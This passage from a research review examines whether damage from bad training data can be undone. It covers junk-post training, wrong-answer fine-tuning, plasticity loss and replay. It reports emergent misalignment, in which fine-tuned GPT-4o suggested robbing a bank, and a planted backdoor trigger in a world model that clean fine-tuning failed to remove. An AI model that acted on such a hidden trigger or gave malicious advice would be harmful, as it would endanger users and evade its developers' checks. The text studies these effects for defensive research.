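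A control given the same repair training would separate the effect of the junk data from that of the repair. Xing and colleagues have such a control at the smallest dose, 5,000 Alpaca examples, and the junk model was clearly worse than this control-post model. They do not report the control-post model's score after 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from the repair.

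The Alpaca data may be a poor replacement for what the model lost. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been instruction-tuned by its developer, and 5,000 Alpaca examples seem to have made it worse even without any posts. On ARC-Challenge without step-by-step reasoning, the untouched model scored 53.2% and the model tuned only on Alpaca scored 47.5%. These scores come from separate sets of runs, but matching conditions in the two sets differ by less than 2 points on this test. Examples in the full Alpaca set also average under 120 tokens, including the instruction and the answer, so they offer little practice in long reasoning to a model whose main fault is skipping it.

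The attempted repair also used little clean pretraining text, only twice the amount of junk, whereas pretraining normally uses many billions of tokens. The remaining gaps therefore show only that a small amount of retraining does not fully repair the damage.

Even so, instruction tuning showed that much of the damage to long-text skills was only loss of access. After continual pretraining but before instruction tuning, the junk model scored 29.6 on RULER and the control-post model 80.7. After tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, they scored 71.8 and 90.9, narrowing the gap from 51 points to 19. Alpaca does not teach a model to search long documents, so most of that ability must have survived the junk. On ARC-Challenge without step-by-step reasoning, however, the same tuning widened the gap from 5.2 to 7.1 points, so the junk must have done more there than weaken the model's ability to follow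 instructions.

The damage also depended on the learning rate. At a tenth of the usual rate, the junk model scored 87.6 on RULER and the control-post model 91.9. At ten times the usual rate, they scored 11.6 and 40.3, so even training on the control posts did severe damage. Lower rates protect the model partly because it learns less from the new text, whether that text is good or bad.

The study therefore gives good evidence that junk posts harm a model more than the same amount of better text, but much weaker evidence that the harm is permanent.

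### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

False answers contaminate training data more directly than junk posts do. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested how many wrong answers the data can contain before the model gets worse. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, and varied the share of correct answers from 10% to 90%. Some wrong answers were obvious and others subtle.

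The study concludes that at least half the answers in the fine-tuning data must be correct for a model to perform well and behave safely. The original GPT-4o still beat nearly all the fine-tuned versions, answering 96% to 100% of questions correctly, depending on the field.

These results are hard to use for setting a safety limit because the paper contradicts itself about small amounts of wrong data. According to the abstract, 10% to 25% wrong answers dramatically reduce performance in the field they cover, but the results section describes the effect of the same amounts as insignificant. In finance, health and law, performance rose most steeply when the share of correct answers went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. This suggests a gradual curve rather than a sharp threshold at 50%.

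The experiment also lacks a model fine-tuned only on correct answers. For the 100% correct point, Ouyang and colleagues use the original GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned in the experiment. The shortfall at 90% correct could therefore come from the wrong answers or from the fine-tuning itself, which is the problem that Xing and colleagues' control group was meant to solve. The model was also trained on correct and wrong answers together, so the experiment shows how much correct data can limit the harm during training but not whether it can undo the harm later.

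In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) compared different kinds of bad answer. They fine-tuned 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion weights on about 11,000 questions and corrupted between 25% and 100% of the answers. Some answers had their words or letters in reverse order. Others were normal sentences that answered a different question or contradicted what the question asked for.

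When only a quarter of the training answers were reversed, the models wrote backwards almost every time. They learned false and irrelevant content more slowly, and it left their grammar intact. Larger models learned the wrong content more readily than smaller ones.

Models trained on answers with the words in reverse order kept much of their knowledge but wrote their answers backwards. When a quarter of the training answers had been reversed, about 45% of the model's answers were correct once Scaria and colleagues put the words back in order. An ordinary test, which leaves the words reversed, would suggest that the model had lost nearly everything it knew. Accuracy was close to zero after training on reversed letters, but this doesn't show that those models had lost more knowledge. Language models handle text in tokens, which makes it hard for them to spell whole answers backwards, so they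 may have known answers that they couldn't write.

Scaria and colleagues did not try to repair any of these models, so their results show how readily a model learns a bad pattern, but not how hard that pattern is to remove.

### Misbehaviour that a few good examples reversed

Fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one field can make it behave badly in others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied this effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For example, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

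They then tried to reverse the effect in a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After they fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps, or about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers to their test questions were malicious, and this was a single ambiguous answer. When they used correct health advice instead, which had nothing to do with code, 0.5% of the answers were malicious.

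The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests. Every kind of misbehaviour became rarer, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that advice from another field mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading, while examples from the same field also undo what the model learned from the bad data.

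To find out what the bad training had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. They looked for features that had become more active after the bad fine-tuning. One of these was normally active when the text quoted morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the activations of the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from those of the misaligned models made such answers rarer.

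These experiments suggest that the model had learned from its pretraining text to imitate villains, and that bad fine-tuning made it more likely to use this ability. Imitating a villain helps to predict bad advice, so gradient descent strengthens the imitation in all contexts. Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer, had the same effect when the score rewarded wrong answers. A score contains far too little information to teach a new character, which also suggests that the model had already learned the character.

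Later work supports this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four openly available models. They returned misaligned models to nearly their original rate of bad behaviour by adjusting single features. They traced the features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agents. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise attributes the misbehaviour to a small set of directions that the model had before the bad training.

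Adjusting a feature does not show the model any good answers, so the ability to give them must have survived the bad training. The 120 good examples could have taught the model to behave well from scratch, but this is unlikely because the health advice in them also improved its answers about money and politics.

Wang and colleagues warn that their result does not apply to every kind of misbehaviour, because good data can worsen a fault that has a different cause. In other experiments, they found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide to users, and that it did so more often after fine-tuning on harmless text written by people.

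They also found that GPT-4o was already mildly misaligned when 25% of the training examples gave subtly wrong health advice, whereas Ouyang and colleagues saw a noticeable effect on moral behaviour only above 75%. Both teams used GPT-4o and 6,000 examples, so differences in the data or the grading probably explain the disagreement. The toxic persona became more active with as little as 5% bad data, a level at which no misbehaviour appeared in the tests.

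### Planted poison and the strength of the repair

An attacker can design a fault that ordinary tests do not reveal. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted one in a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. A robot controller can learn by practising on these predictions. In one experiment, a controller trained this way made a simulated figure walk normally until a small patch appeared in its camera image, and then the figure failed.

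Riaño and colleagues tried to repair the world model by fine-tuning it on clean data, without showing it the patch. They fine-tuned an unpoisoned model the same way, then trained a new controller on each model. The table gives each controller's walking score. Before fine-tuning, the controller for the poisoned model scored 961 without the patch and 42 with it.

| Clean data | Learning rate | Poisoned model, no patch | Poisoned model, with patch | Unpoisoned model, no patch |
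|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 0.0001 | 952 | 17 | 957 |
| Full set | 0.001 | 811 | 65 | 863 |
| Full set | 0.003 | 648 | 670 | 156 |
| Small set | 0.0001 | 964 | 49 | 957 |
| Small set | 0.001 | 959 | 120 | 890 |
| Small set | 0.003 | 52 | 59 | 51 |

Gentle fine-tuning kept the figure walking well but left the fault in place. At the highest learning rate, the patch no longer made a difference, but the fine-tuning itself did serious damage. With the full set of clean data, the unpoisoned model's score fell from 957 to 156. With the small set, every controller failed with or without the patch, so the patch had no normal behaviour left to disrupt.

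After the strongest repair with the full set, the poisoned model performed better than the unpoisoned one, scoring 648 to its 156. The poison is unlikely to have protected it. Each setting has only one score, so the difference may only show that training at such a high learning rate gives unpredictable results. The exact loss of performance from removing the fault is therefore uncertain, but no setting removed it without a substantial loss.

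In another repair method, Riaño and colleagues removed a fifth of the units in part of the world model, choosing those that looked most suspicious on clean data. The controller then stopped making the attacker's chosen movement and scored 920 without the patch, but it still scored only 22 with the patch. A test that looked only for that movement would have missed the remaining damage.

### Why clean data repairs some faults and misses others

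A model with four weights can show why a few examples reversed the misbehaviour while clean training left the poison in place. The first weight is for questions about code, the second is for questions about health, the third is for both, and the fourth is only for a trigger. A code question is the input (1, 0, 1, 0) and a health question is (0, 1, 1, 0). An answer of 1 stands for good behaviour, and higher answers are worse.

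A single bad code example has a target of 2. Training on it for one step, at a learning rate of 0.5, raises the code weight and the shared weight by 0.5 each. The health answer gets worse too, although the bad example had nothing to do with health. The last two rows show alternative repairs, each a single step at the same learning rate:

| Stage | Weights | Code answer | Health answer |
|---|---|---|---|
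| Start | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| After the bad code example | (1.5, 1, 0.5, 0) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Repair with a good code example | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Repair with a good health example | (1.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0) | 1.75 | 1 |

The good code example undoes all the damage. The good health example fully corrects the health answer but only partly corrects the code answer, because it can't change the code weight. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repaired GPT-4o with secure code and with health advice. In a large model, the toxic persona acts as the shared weight. Almost any good example helps to correct it because so many answers depend on it.

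Suppose an attacker sets the trigger weight to 5 in the original model. A code question with the trigger is (1, 0, 1, 1), and the model outputs 6 for it. Clean questions always have a 0 in the last place, so the gradient for the trigger weight is zero. Clean training can't change that weight, whatever the learning rate or number of examples.

In real networks, the response to a trigger passes through weights that clean inputs also use, so strong clean training can disrupt it by accident. But the clean data doesn't push those weights towards a correct response to the trigger. Training steps large enough to break the response also disturb abilities the model needs, and a small clean dataset contains too little to restore them. More clean data may make this trade-off less severe, although in Riaño and colleagues' experiment even the full set was not enough.

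Damage from junk posts probably has elements of both cases. The habit of skipping reasoning affects many answers, so examples of careful reasoning might correct it as quickly as good advice corrected the toxic persona. The Alpaca examples were too short to test this well. Junk may also have changed many weights in ways that short, general instructions do not correct, which would explain why the gap on ARC-Challenge remained.

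The experiments also used different criteria for repair. Wang and colleagues mainly checked whether GPT-4o still gave malicious answers. Xing and colleagues required Llama 3 8B to regain its original scores on reasoning, long texts and safety. If GPT-4o had lost 10 points on science questions during its training on insecure code, the test for malicious answers would not have shown it.

When misbehaviour is visible, a developer can also check whether a repair has worked by asking the model ordinary questions. If the misbehaviour needs a trigger that the developer doesn't know, the developer can measure only how much the repair harms the model's other abilities. In Riaño and colleagues' experiment, that developer would probably have chosen the lowest learning rate, which kept the walking score at 952 but left the fault in place.

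## Early training that limits what a network can learn later

Xing and colleagues could not fully repair the models they had trained on junk data, possibly because the repair data was unsuitable. But a repair can fail even with perfect data if earlier training has damaged the network's ability to learn. Researchers have shown this repeatedly in small image networks. The evidence for language models is newer. It is also less direct, because most studies compare a model with an earlier version of itself rather than with a newly initialized network.

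### Critical learning periods

Losing the use of one eye does lasting damage to kittens early in life but little later on. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether image networks have a similar critical period. They trained a network to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs. During the first part of training, they blurred each image by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained the network on the sharp images for another 160 epochs (passes through the training set). A control network trained only on sharp images, for the same 160 epochs.

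Networks that trained on blurred images for more than about 40 to 60 epochs ended up much less accurate than the control, with up to three times as many errors. A 40-epoch period of blurred images did the most harm around epoch 30, when a normal network is still improving quickly, and little or none later.

Networks first trained with the images upside down or the labels swapped soon caught up with the control. Upside-down photographs still contain fine edges and textures, so the lower layers can learn useful features from them. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred images that photographs have no fine detail.

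They conclude that no amount of further training can repair the damage, but they tested only 160 epochs in the main experiment, so the loss is only known to be irreversible within that budget. This is still striking because the same budget was enough to train a fresh network.

### The explanation from Fisher information

Achille and colleagues explain the critical period with Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. They add it up over all the weights:

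$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y \mid x)}\left[\lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training image, and $y$ is a label drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities $p_w(y \mid x)$. The gradient $\nabla_w$ measures how the log-probability of that label changes with each weight. The trace of the Fisher information matrix $F$, written $\mathrm{tr}(F)$, is the sum of its diagonal entries.

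In normal training, the trace rose sharply during the early epochs and then fell, even though accuracy kept improving slightly. Networks were most sensitive to blur when the trace was high. A network trained only on sharp images had most of its Fisher information in the middle layers, while one trained on blurred images had most of it in the top layer. The information shifted back to the middle layers if the blur ended early, but hardly moved if it ended late. Achille and colleagues therefore attribute the lasting deficit to a loss of "Information Plasticity", the ability to redistribute information between layers.

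This evidence is only a correlation, and the falling trace may have a simpler cause. Suppose a network has one weight $w$ and gives a label the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. Its Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% but only about 0.02 when $p$ is 98%. The trace can therefore fall just because the network has become more confident. The comparison between layers is better evidence because it shows a difference between networks that recovered and those that did not.

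### Warm starts

Early training can do harm even when it uses the same kind of images as later training, rather than blurred ones. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) trained an 18-layer image network on a random half of a dataset until it stopped improving, then on the whole dataset, and compared it with a new network trained on the whole dataset from the start. The table gives both networks' accuracy on images that neither had trained on. SGD is gradient descent on small batches of examples, and Adam is a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight.

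| Images | Method | Fresh network | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | SGD | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | SGD | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |

Both networks fitted the training images equally well, so the warm start harmed only performance on new images. A few epochs on the first half were enough to cause this harm. The same procedure lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a model with a single layer, by less than one percentage point. The loss function of logistic regression has only one minimum, so training reaches much the same solution wherever it starts.

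Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting again. The final weights of these networks had little relation to their weights after the first round of training, so the networks seem to have caught up by discarding most of what they had learned in that round. This deficit is therefore reversible if the developer can train the network all over again.

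Ash and Adams propose a cheaper remedy, which they call "shrink and perturb". Before each new round of training, they change every weight as follows:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, w_{\text{old}} + \text{noise}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

Suppose the last layer gives two classes scores of 4 and 2, which correspond to probabilities of 88% and 12%. Halving that layer's weights halves the scores and changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%, so the network still chooses the same class but with less confidence. This matters because new images produced much larger gradients than familiar ones after an ordinary warm start, and shrinking the weights reduced that difference.

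Ash and Adams report that the method closes the accuracy gap in several settings and that the network learns faster than a fresh one. Stronger shrinking tended to improve accuracy but lengthened training, because it left less of the earlier learning in place. They kept all the old images in the second round, so the network could relearn anything the noise had destroyed. A developer who no longer has the old data would lack this safeguard.

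### Loss of plasticity over many tasks

A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn over a long series of tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) traces the first reports to 2000. It cites a 2024 *Nature* paper by Dohare and colleagues as evidence that the problem tends to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks. Those experiments used tasks based on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

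*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) describes two signs of the problem in networks trained on a sequence of scrambled versions of MNIST, much like those Kirkpatrick and colleagues used. The share of dead units rose, and the average size of the weights kept growing.

A network with one weight shows how a unit can die. Its input is always 1, and its output is the weight if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The weight starts at 1, and the network trains on two tasks in turn, neither of which contains bad data. The first task requires an output of 0. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 1.5, one step moves the weight to −0.5, which solves the task. The second task requires an output of 1. Raising the weight slightly, to −0.4, would still give an output of 0, so the gradient is zero and the weight never moves. A fresh network with a weight of 0.5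 would get close to the required output within a few steps.

Large weights slow learning in a different way. In a network with normalization, often only the direction of a weight vector matters, and a step of a given size turns a longer vector less. A perpendicular step that turns a vector of length 1 by 5.7 degrees turns one of length 10 by only 0.6 degrees.

It is unclear whether dead units or the size of the weights matters more. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that both were associated with poorer performance, but dead units seemed to add no predictive value once weight size was taken into account. This analysis does not show that either one causes the poorer performance. The 2023 paper has more direct evidence that dead units matter, because methods that kept units alive significantly reduced the loss of plasticity.

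Dohare and colleagues' remedy is continual backpropagation, which regularly measures how active each unit is and gives the least active ones new random weights. This would make the one-weight network able to learn again, and in a larger network it would not reset the most active units. However, a unit with low average activity may still be useful. If it responds only to one rare subject, it would be inactive on most data, and reinitialising it could erase what the network knew about that subject.

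### Plasticity in language models

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for the same decline in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those representing the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

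Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. Larger models also gained more from the other languages before the decline began. To estimate when it starts, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula that takes a model's size in weights, $P$, and gives the number of 5-billion-token blocks, $T$, after which the decline should begin:

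$$T = 0.000013 \times P^{0.8269}$$

Doubling a model's size multiplies the number of tokens it can train on before the decline by only about 1.8, because the exponent is below 1. The formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion weights and 9 trillion for one with seven billion. Developers have already exceeded these amounts by training Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens. But the prediction for seven billion weights extends the formula to a model more than 20 times larger than any in the experiment.

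The measure also omits the most important comparison, which is with a fresh network. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared each model only with its own performance after one cycle. Even after its decline began, a model might still have learned Vietnamese faster than a fresh network because of what it knew about other languages. The experiment shows that long training can reduce the ability to learn, but not that starting again would be better.

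Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of language were not the only cause. The usual signs, inactive units and growing weights, did not explain the decline either. In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer were nearly inactive, but in a 12-million-weight model, plasticity kept falling even though the number of such units did not rise. A model with 106 million weights got worse while its average weight was shrinking.

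Fully resetting a language model can be a bad choice even if it has lost plasticity. *FIRE* (2026) tested continual pretraining from checkpoints taken at different stages. Models did worse after longer initial pretraining, but a full reset did no better because it also erased everything they had learned. Partial reinitialisation worked better, restoring some ability to learn while keeping much of the old knowledge. In the warm-start experiments, by contrast, a fresh network could catch up because the second dataset contained all of the first.

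### Overtraining

Language models may also become harder to fine-tune if their pretraining goes on too long. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with one billion weights. The base model improved throughout. But after instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and by about 2% on ARC science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

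They did not see this in a model with seven billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The effect on OLMo-1B also depended on the task. When they trained it to answer questions about images, its scores on that task kept improving with longer pretraining, although it lost more of its existing abilities.

Springer and colleagues attribute the problem to growing sensitivity. In small models, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage after longer pretraining. They explain this with a simple two-layer network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but it also gives the noise something new to damage. The two effects together are roughly

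$$\text{change in loss with noise} \approx (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\gamma$ is the size of the noise. Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 2. Learning a feature of strength 5 then lowers the noisy network's loss by 15, and one of strength 3 lowers it by 3. A feature of strength 1 would lower the loss by 1 without noise, but it raises it by 1 with noise. Further pretraining therefore improves the base model while making the altered one worse.

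Overtraining mainly makes a model more prone to forgetting, whereas loss of plasticity is a reduced ability to learn. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat the OLMo-1B results as agreeing with their formula because the decline began at a similar number of tokens. But the two problems differ, since an overtrained model's weights are too easily disturbed and a dead unit's weights cannot change. Only OLMo-1B's lower score on AlpacaEval, which measures the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, suggests that it also learned less well.

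### Later tests and the role of the learning rate

Another weakness of the OLMo-1B comparison is that all the checkpoints came from one training run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so the later checkpoint had both more tokens and a lower learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling rate causes much of the harm. They confirmed that later checkpoints forget more, mostly in models with one to three billion weights. In SmolLM3, which has three billion weights, the learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, and forgetting jumped when the rate began to fall.

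Rofin and colleagues explain this through sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their current values. High learning rates keep a network out of sharp valleys in the loss because large steps would carry it out again. When the rate falls, the network can settle into a sharper valley, where the same fine-tuning step does more damage. They acknowledge that their evidence linking falling rates to sharpness is correlational.

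In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly by pretraining models with and without a falling learning rate. After fine-tuning, the models pretrained at a constant rate beat the best alternative by 0.3 points with one billion weights and 1.1 points with eight billion, even though they had been worse before fine-tuning. These gains are small, but they show that the better base model is not always the better one to fine-tune.

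The learning rate may not be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues also pretrained models with 15 million to 90 million weights and lowered the rate to zero in every run. Longer pretraining still made these models more sensitive. But longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so this doesn't completely separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of longer training. The largest model in any of these overtraining experiments had eight billion weights, so it is unclear how much the problem affects the much larger models that companies deploy.

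Changing the training method late in pretraining can reduce this sensitivity. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) used a method that favors weights whose loss stays low even after the small change that would raise it most. They again found that ordinary models became more sensitive with longer pretraining, though this is not an independent replication because three of them had worked on the original overtraining study. They then trained OLMo-2-1B, which had already seen 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion, either with their method or in the usual way. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model trained with their method had forgotten 31% less.

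## Repair by relearning

The most direct way to repair a network that has forgotten something is to teach it the same thing again. The savings, meaning the reduction in training needed the second time, show how much of the first learning this repair can build on.

### Savings, from Ebbinghaus to neural networks

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced savings as a measure in his 1885 book on memory. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and relearned them. If a list took 20 minutes the first time and 12 minutes the second, the savings were 8 minutes, or 40%.

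Hetherington and Seidenberg applied this idea to the addition network that had seemed to forget catastrophically. They trained it on the ones problems for 40 passes, on the twos for another 40, and then on the ones and threes together. If training on the twos had completely erased what the network had learned about the ones, it should have learned the ones and the threes at the same rate. Over the first 25 passes, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A new network trained on both sets from the start did equally well on each, so the ones were not simply easier.

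Hetherington and Seidenberg also stress how fast the network relearned the ones, with accuracy rising from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. This is weaker evidence of savings than it looks, because the network did about as well on the threes during those first five passes. It had already practised addition for 80 passes, which probably helped with both old and new problems. Having learned the ones before gave a visible advantage only over the longer period.

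### Savings for single facts

Addition problems have a lot in common, so the savings might reflect a general skill more than memory of particular answers. Zhou tested for memory of individual facts, using 576 invented ones and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights. The facts answered six kinds of question, each with eight possible answers. Zhou left out any fact whose right answer the model already ranked first.

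Zhou used the two matched histories, with and without the fact, and a third in which the model learned a wrong answer to the same question, for example that Myrorak's element is queltrium instead of zoridium. Zhou rotated the facts between histories in separate runs, so each fact could be compared with itself across histories.

Zhou then trained all the models on the same stream of about 3,000 other new facts, without replay. After 100 steps, Zhou retrained copies of each model on one old fact at a time. The main results come from 192 facts not used to choose the settings.

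The score was the log-odds of the right answer among the eight possible ones. A model that guesses gives the right answer a probability of 12.5%, or log-odds of about −1.95. The score excludes all other words, so it doesn't rise when the model learns only what kind of answer to give.

Averaged over the early relearning steps, the log-odds rose by 0.177 nats (natural-log units) more for facts the model had once learned than for control facts. For a fact the model gives a 50% probability, an extra 0.177 nats would raise that to about 54%. The effect is small but consistent across the three random seeds, at 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162 nats.

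The wrong-answer history tests whether practice with the question, regardless of the answer, explains this advantage. Facts with that history gained 0.002 nats less than control facts on average, so there was no sign that practice alone helped. Zhou acknowledges that the wrong answer may also have interfered with the right one. Such interference could have cancelled out a benefit from practice.

Another possible explanation is that the learned facts were still 0.38 to 0.43 nats above the control facts when relearning began. The savings score subtracts each fact's starting level, but facts that start higher might rise at a different rate. When Zhou used fitted curves to compare facts with the same starting level, the advantage was slightly larger, at 0.22 to 0.26 nats.

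Zhou also converted the savings into training updates. Facts the model had never seen took 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a probability of 90%. The learned facts reached it about 0.69 updates sooner than the control facts, a saving of about 18%. This figure is less certain than the 0.177 nats because the never-seen facts were a separate set and, for one of the three seeds, the margin of error included zero. The count also starts from each fact's probability before relearning, so part of the 0.69 must come from the visible lead.

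Visible forgetting predicted savings poorly. The lead over the control facts shrank and then grew again during the stream, but savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250. Savings were −4.89 nats at step 0 because the model already knew the learned facts and had almost nothing to gain from relearning them.

The experiment covers one model, one training method and invented facts, and three seeds are too few to show how much the result varies between training runs. The most serious limit is that forgetting was only partial. The visible lead came close to zero, at 0.09 nats, only with the training on wrong answers that wrecked the model. It is therefore unknown whether a working model would show any savings for a fact it had completely stopped favouring.

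### Why one fact saves so little

A saving of less than one update looks tiny compared with the recoveries in earlier experiments. Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained a model on half of the old questions and recovered nearly all the answers to the other half. A few updates on unrelated names also restored names that a model had unlearned.

The difference may come from the kind of damage each experiment repaired. This is an inference from separate studies, and Zhou did not test it. A few examples can undo a shift in the hidden states that all the old facts share. Zhou retrained the model on a single fact and tested only that fact, so the experiment would have missed any recovery of other facts. A single fact also takes little training to teach from scratch, so relearning it can't save much training.

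Suppose a single shared shift hides 1,000 facts and 20 updates undo it. Teaching those facts from scratch, one at a time, would take about 4,000 updates, so undoing the shift saves 99.5% of them. Now suppose the new training has damaged each fact separately, and surviving traces reduce the updates needed per fact from 4 to 3.3. Relearning them all then takes 3,300 updates, a saving of about 18%. A direct test would retrain Zhou's models on some of the learned facts and measure performance on the rest, with the control history for comparison.

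### Replay in continual pretraining

Developers can also have a network relearn old material continuously by replaying some of it during new training. Hetherington and Seidenberg tried an early version of this, introducing each new set of addition problems while the network was still training on older ones, which they phased out gradually. The network still answered 91% of an earlier set correctly 35 passes after it was last trained on that set.

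Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues tested replay on a much larger scale in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). They trained a language model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English text collection. They then continued training it on either 200 billion tokens of German web text or 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection. Replayed text counted toward these totals, so with 25% replay, a quarter of each batch came from the Pile and the model trained on only 150 billion German tokens.

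The model's loss on the Pile was 2.17 before the second stage. The table shows the loss on old and new text after that stage. The last row is for a new model trained on both collections together.

| Share of old text | Pile, after German | German | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.44 | 2.50 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 | 2.23 | 2.51 |
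| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 | 2.21 | 2.51 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 | not tested | not tested |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 | 2.16 | 2.54 |
| New model, all data | 2.26 | 1.25 | 2.17 | 2.53 |

With German, 1% replay prevented about half of the rise in the Pile loss, and 25% prevented almost nine tenths of it. The 1% was 2 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the original training text. A sample that small can't repeat most of the facts in the Pile, so it probably worked mainly by keeping the model's general command of English in use. The average loss could therefore stay low while the model loses rare facts.

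The average score on English tests also fell from 34.0 to 29.2 after German training without replay, but only to 32.5 with 25% replay. The new model trained on everything scored 32.4 and needed 500 billion tokens, whereas updating the existing model took 200 billion. In a model with about 10 billion weights, 5% replay also came close to full retraining on the two English collections, with an average loss of 1.89 compared with 1.87.

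The learning rate affects forgetting as well. Most developers lower it during pretraining, often along a cosine curve:

$$\eta(s) = \eta_{\min} + \frac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1+\cos \pi s\right)$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 at the start of the decline to 1 at the end. Ibrahim and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003, so it was 0.000165 halfway through. Keeping the rate at its final low value during the second stage caused the least forgetting, but the model learned German less well. Raising the rate again and repeating the decline improved learning of the new text but increased forgetting, which made replay more necessary. They suggest holding the rate constant between datasets and lowering it only when the developer needs a finished model.

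The best share of old text depends on how different the new text is and how much of the old ability the developer needs to keep. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the company DeepSeek used 30% replay when it trained an existing model on another 6 trillion tokens to improve its coding. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method with no fixed share, which selects old and new examples for each batch according to how much the model could still learn from them.

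The choice of old examples matters too. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) compared replaying one biography of every person with replaying two biographies of half the people. The amount of old text was about the same, but the model forgot noticeably less when the replay covered everyone. *SuRe* (2025) favours replaying old text that the model predicts poorly. With one old example for every two new ones, final accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 73.4% for random choice. With one for every 16, the figures were 68.4% and 66.6%, so better selection only partly made up for less replay.

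### The stability gap

A network that still remembers an old task after learning a new one may have temporarily forgotten it during training. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, call this the stability gap. Performance on the old task drops sharply when training on the new task begins, then recovers partly or fully. Researchers had overlooked the drop because they usually tested networks only after each task had finished.

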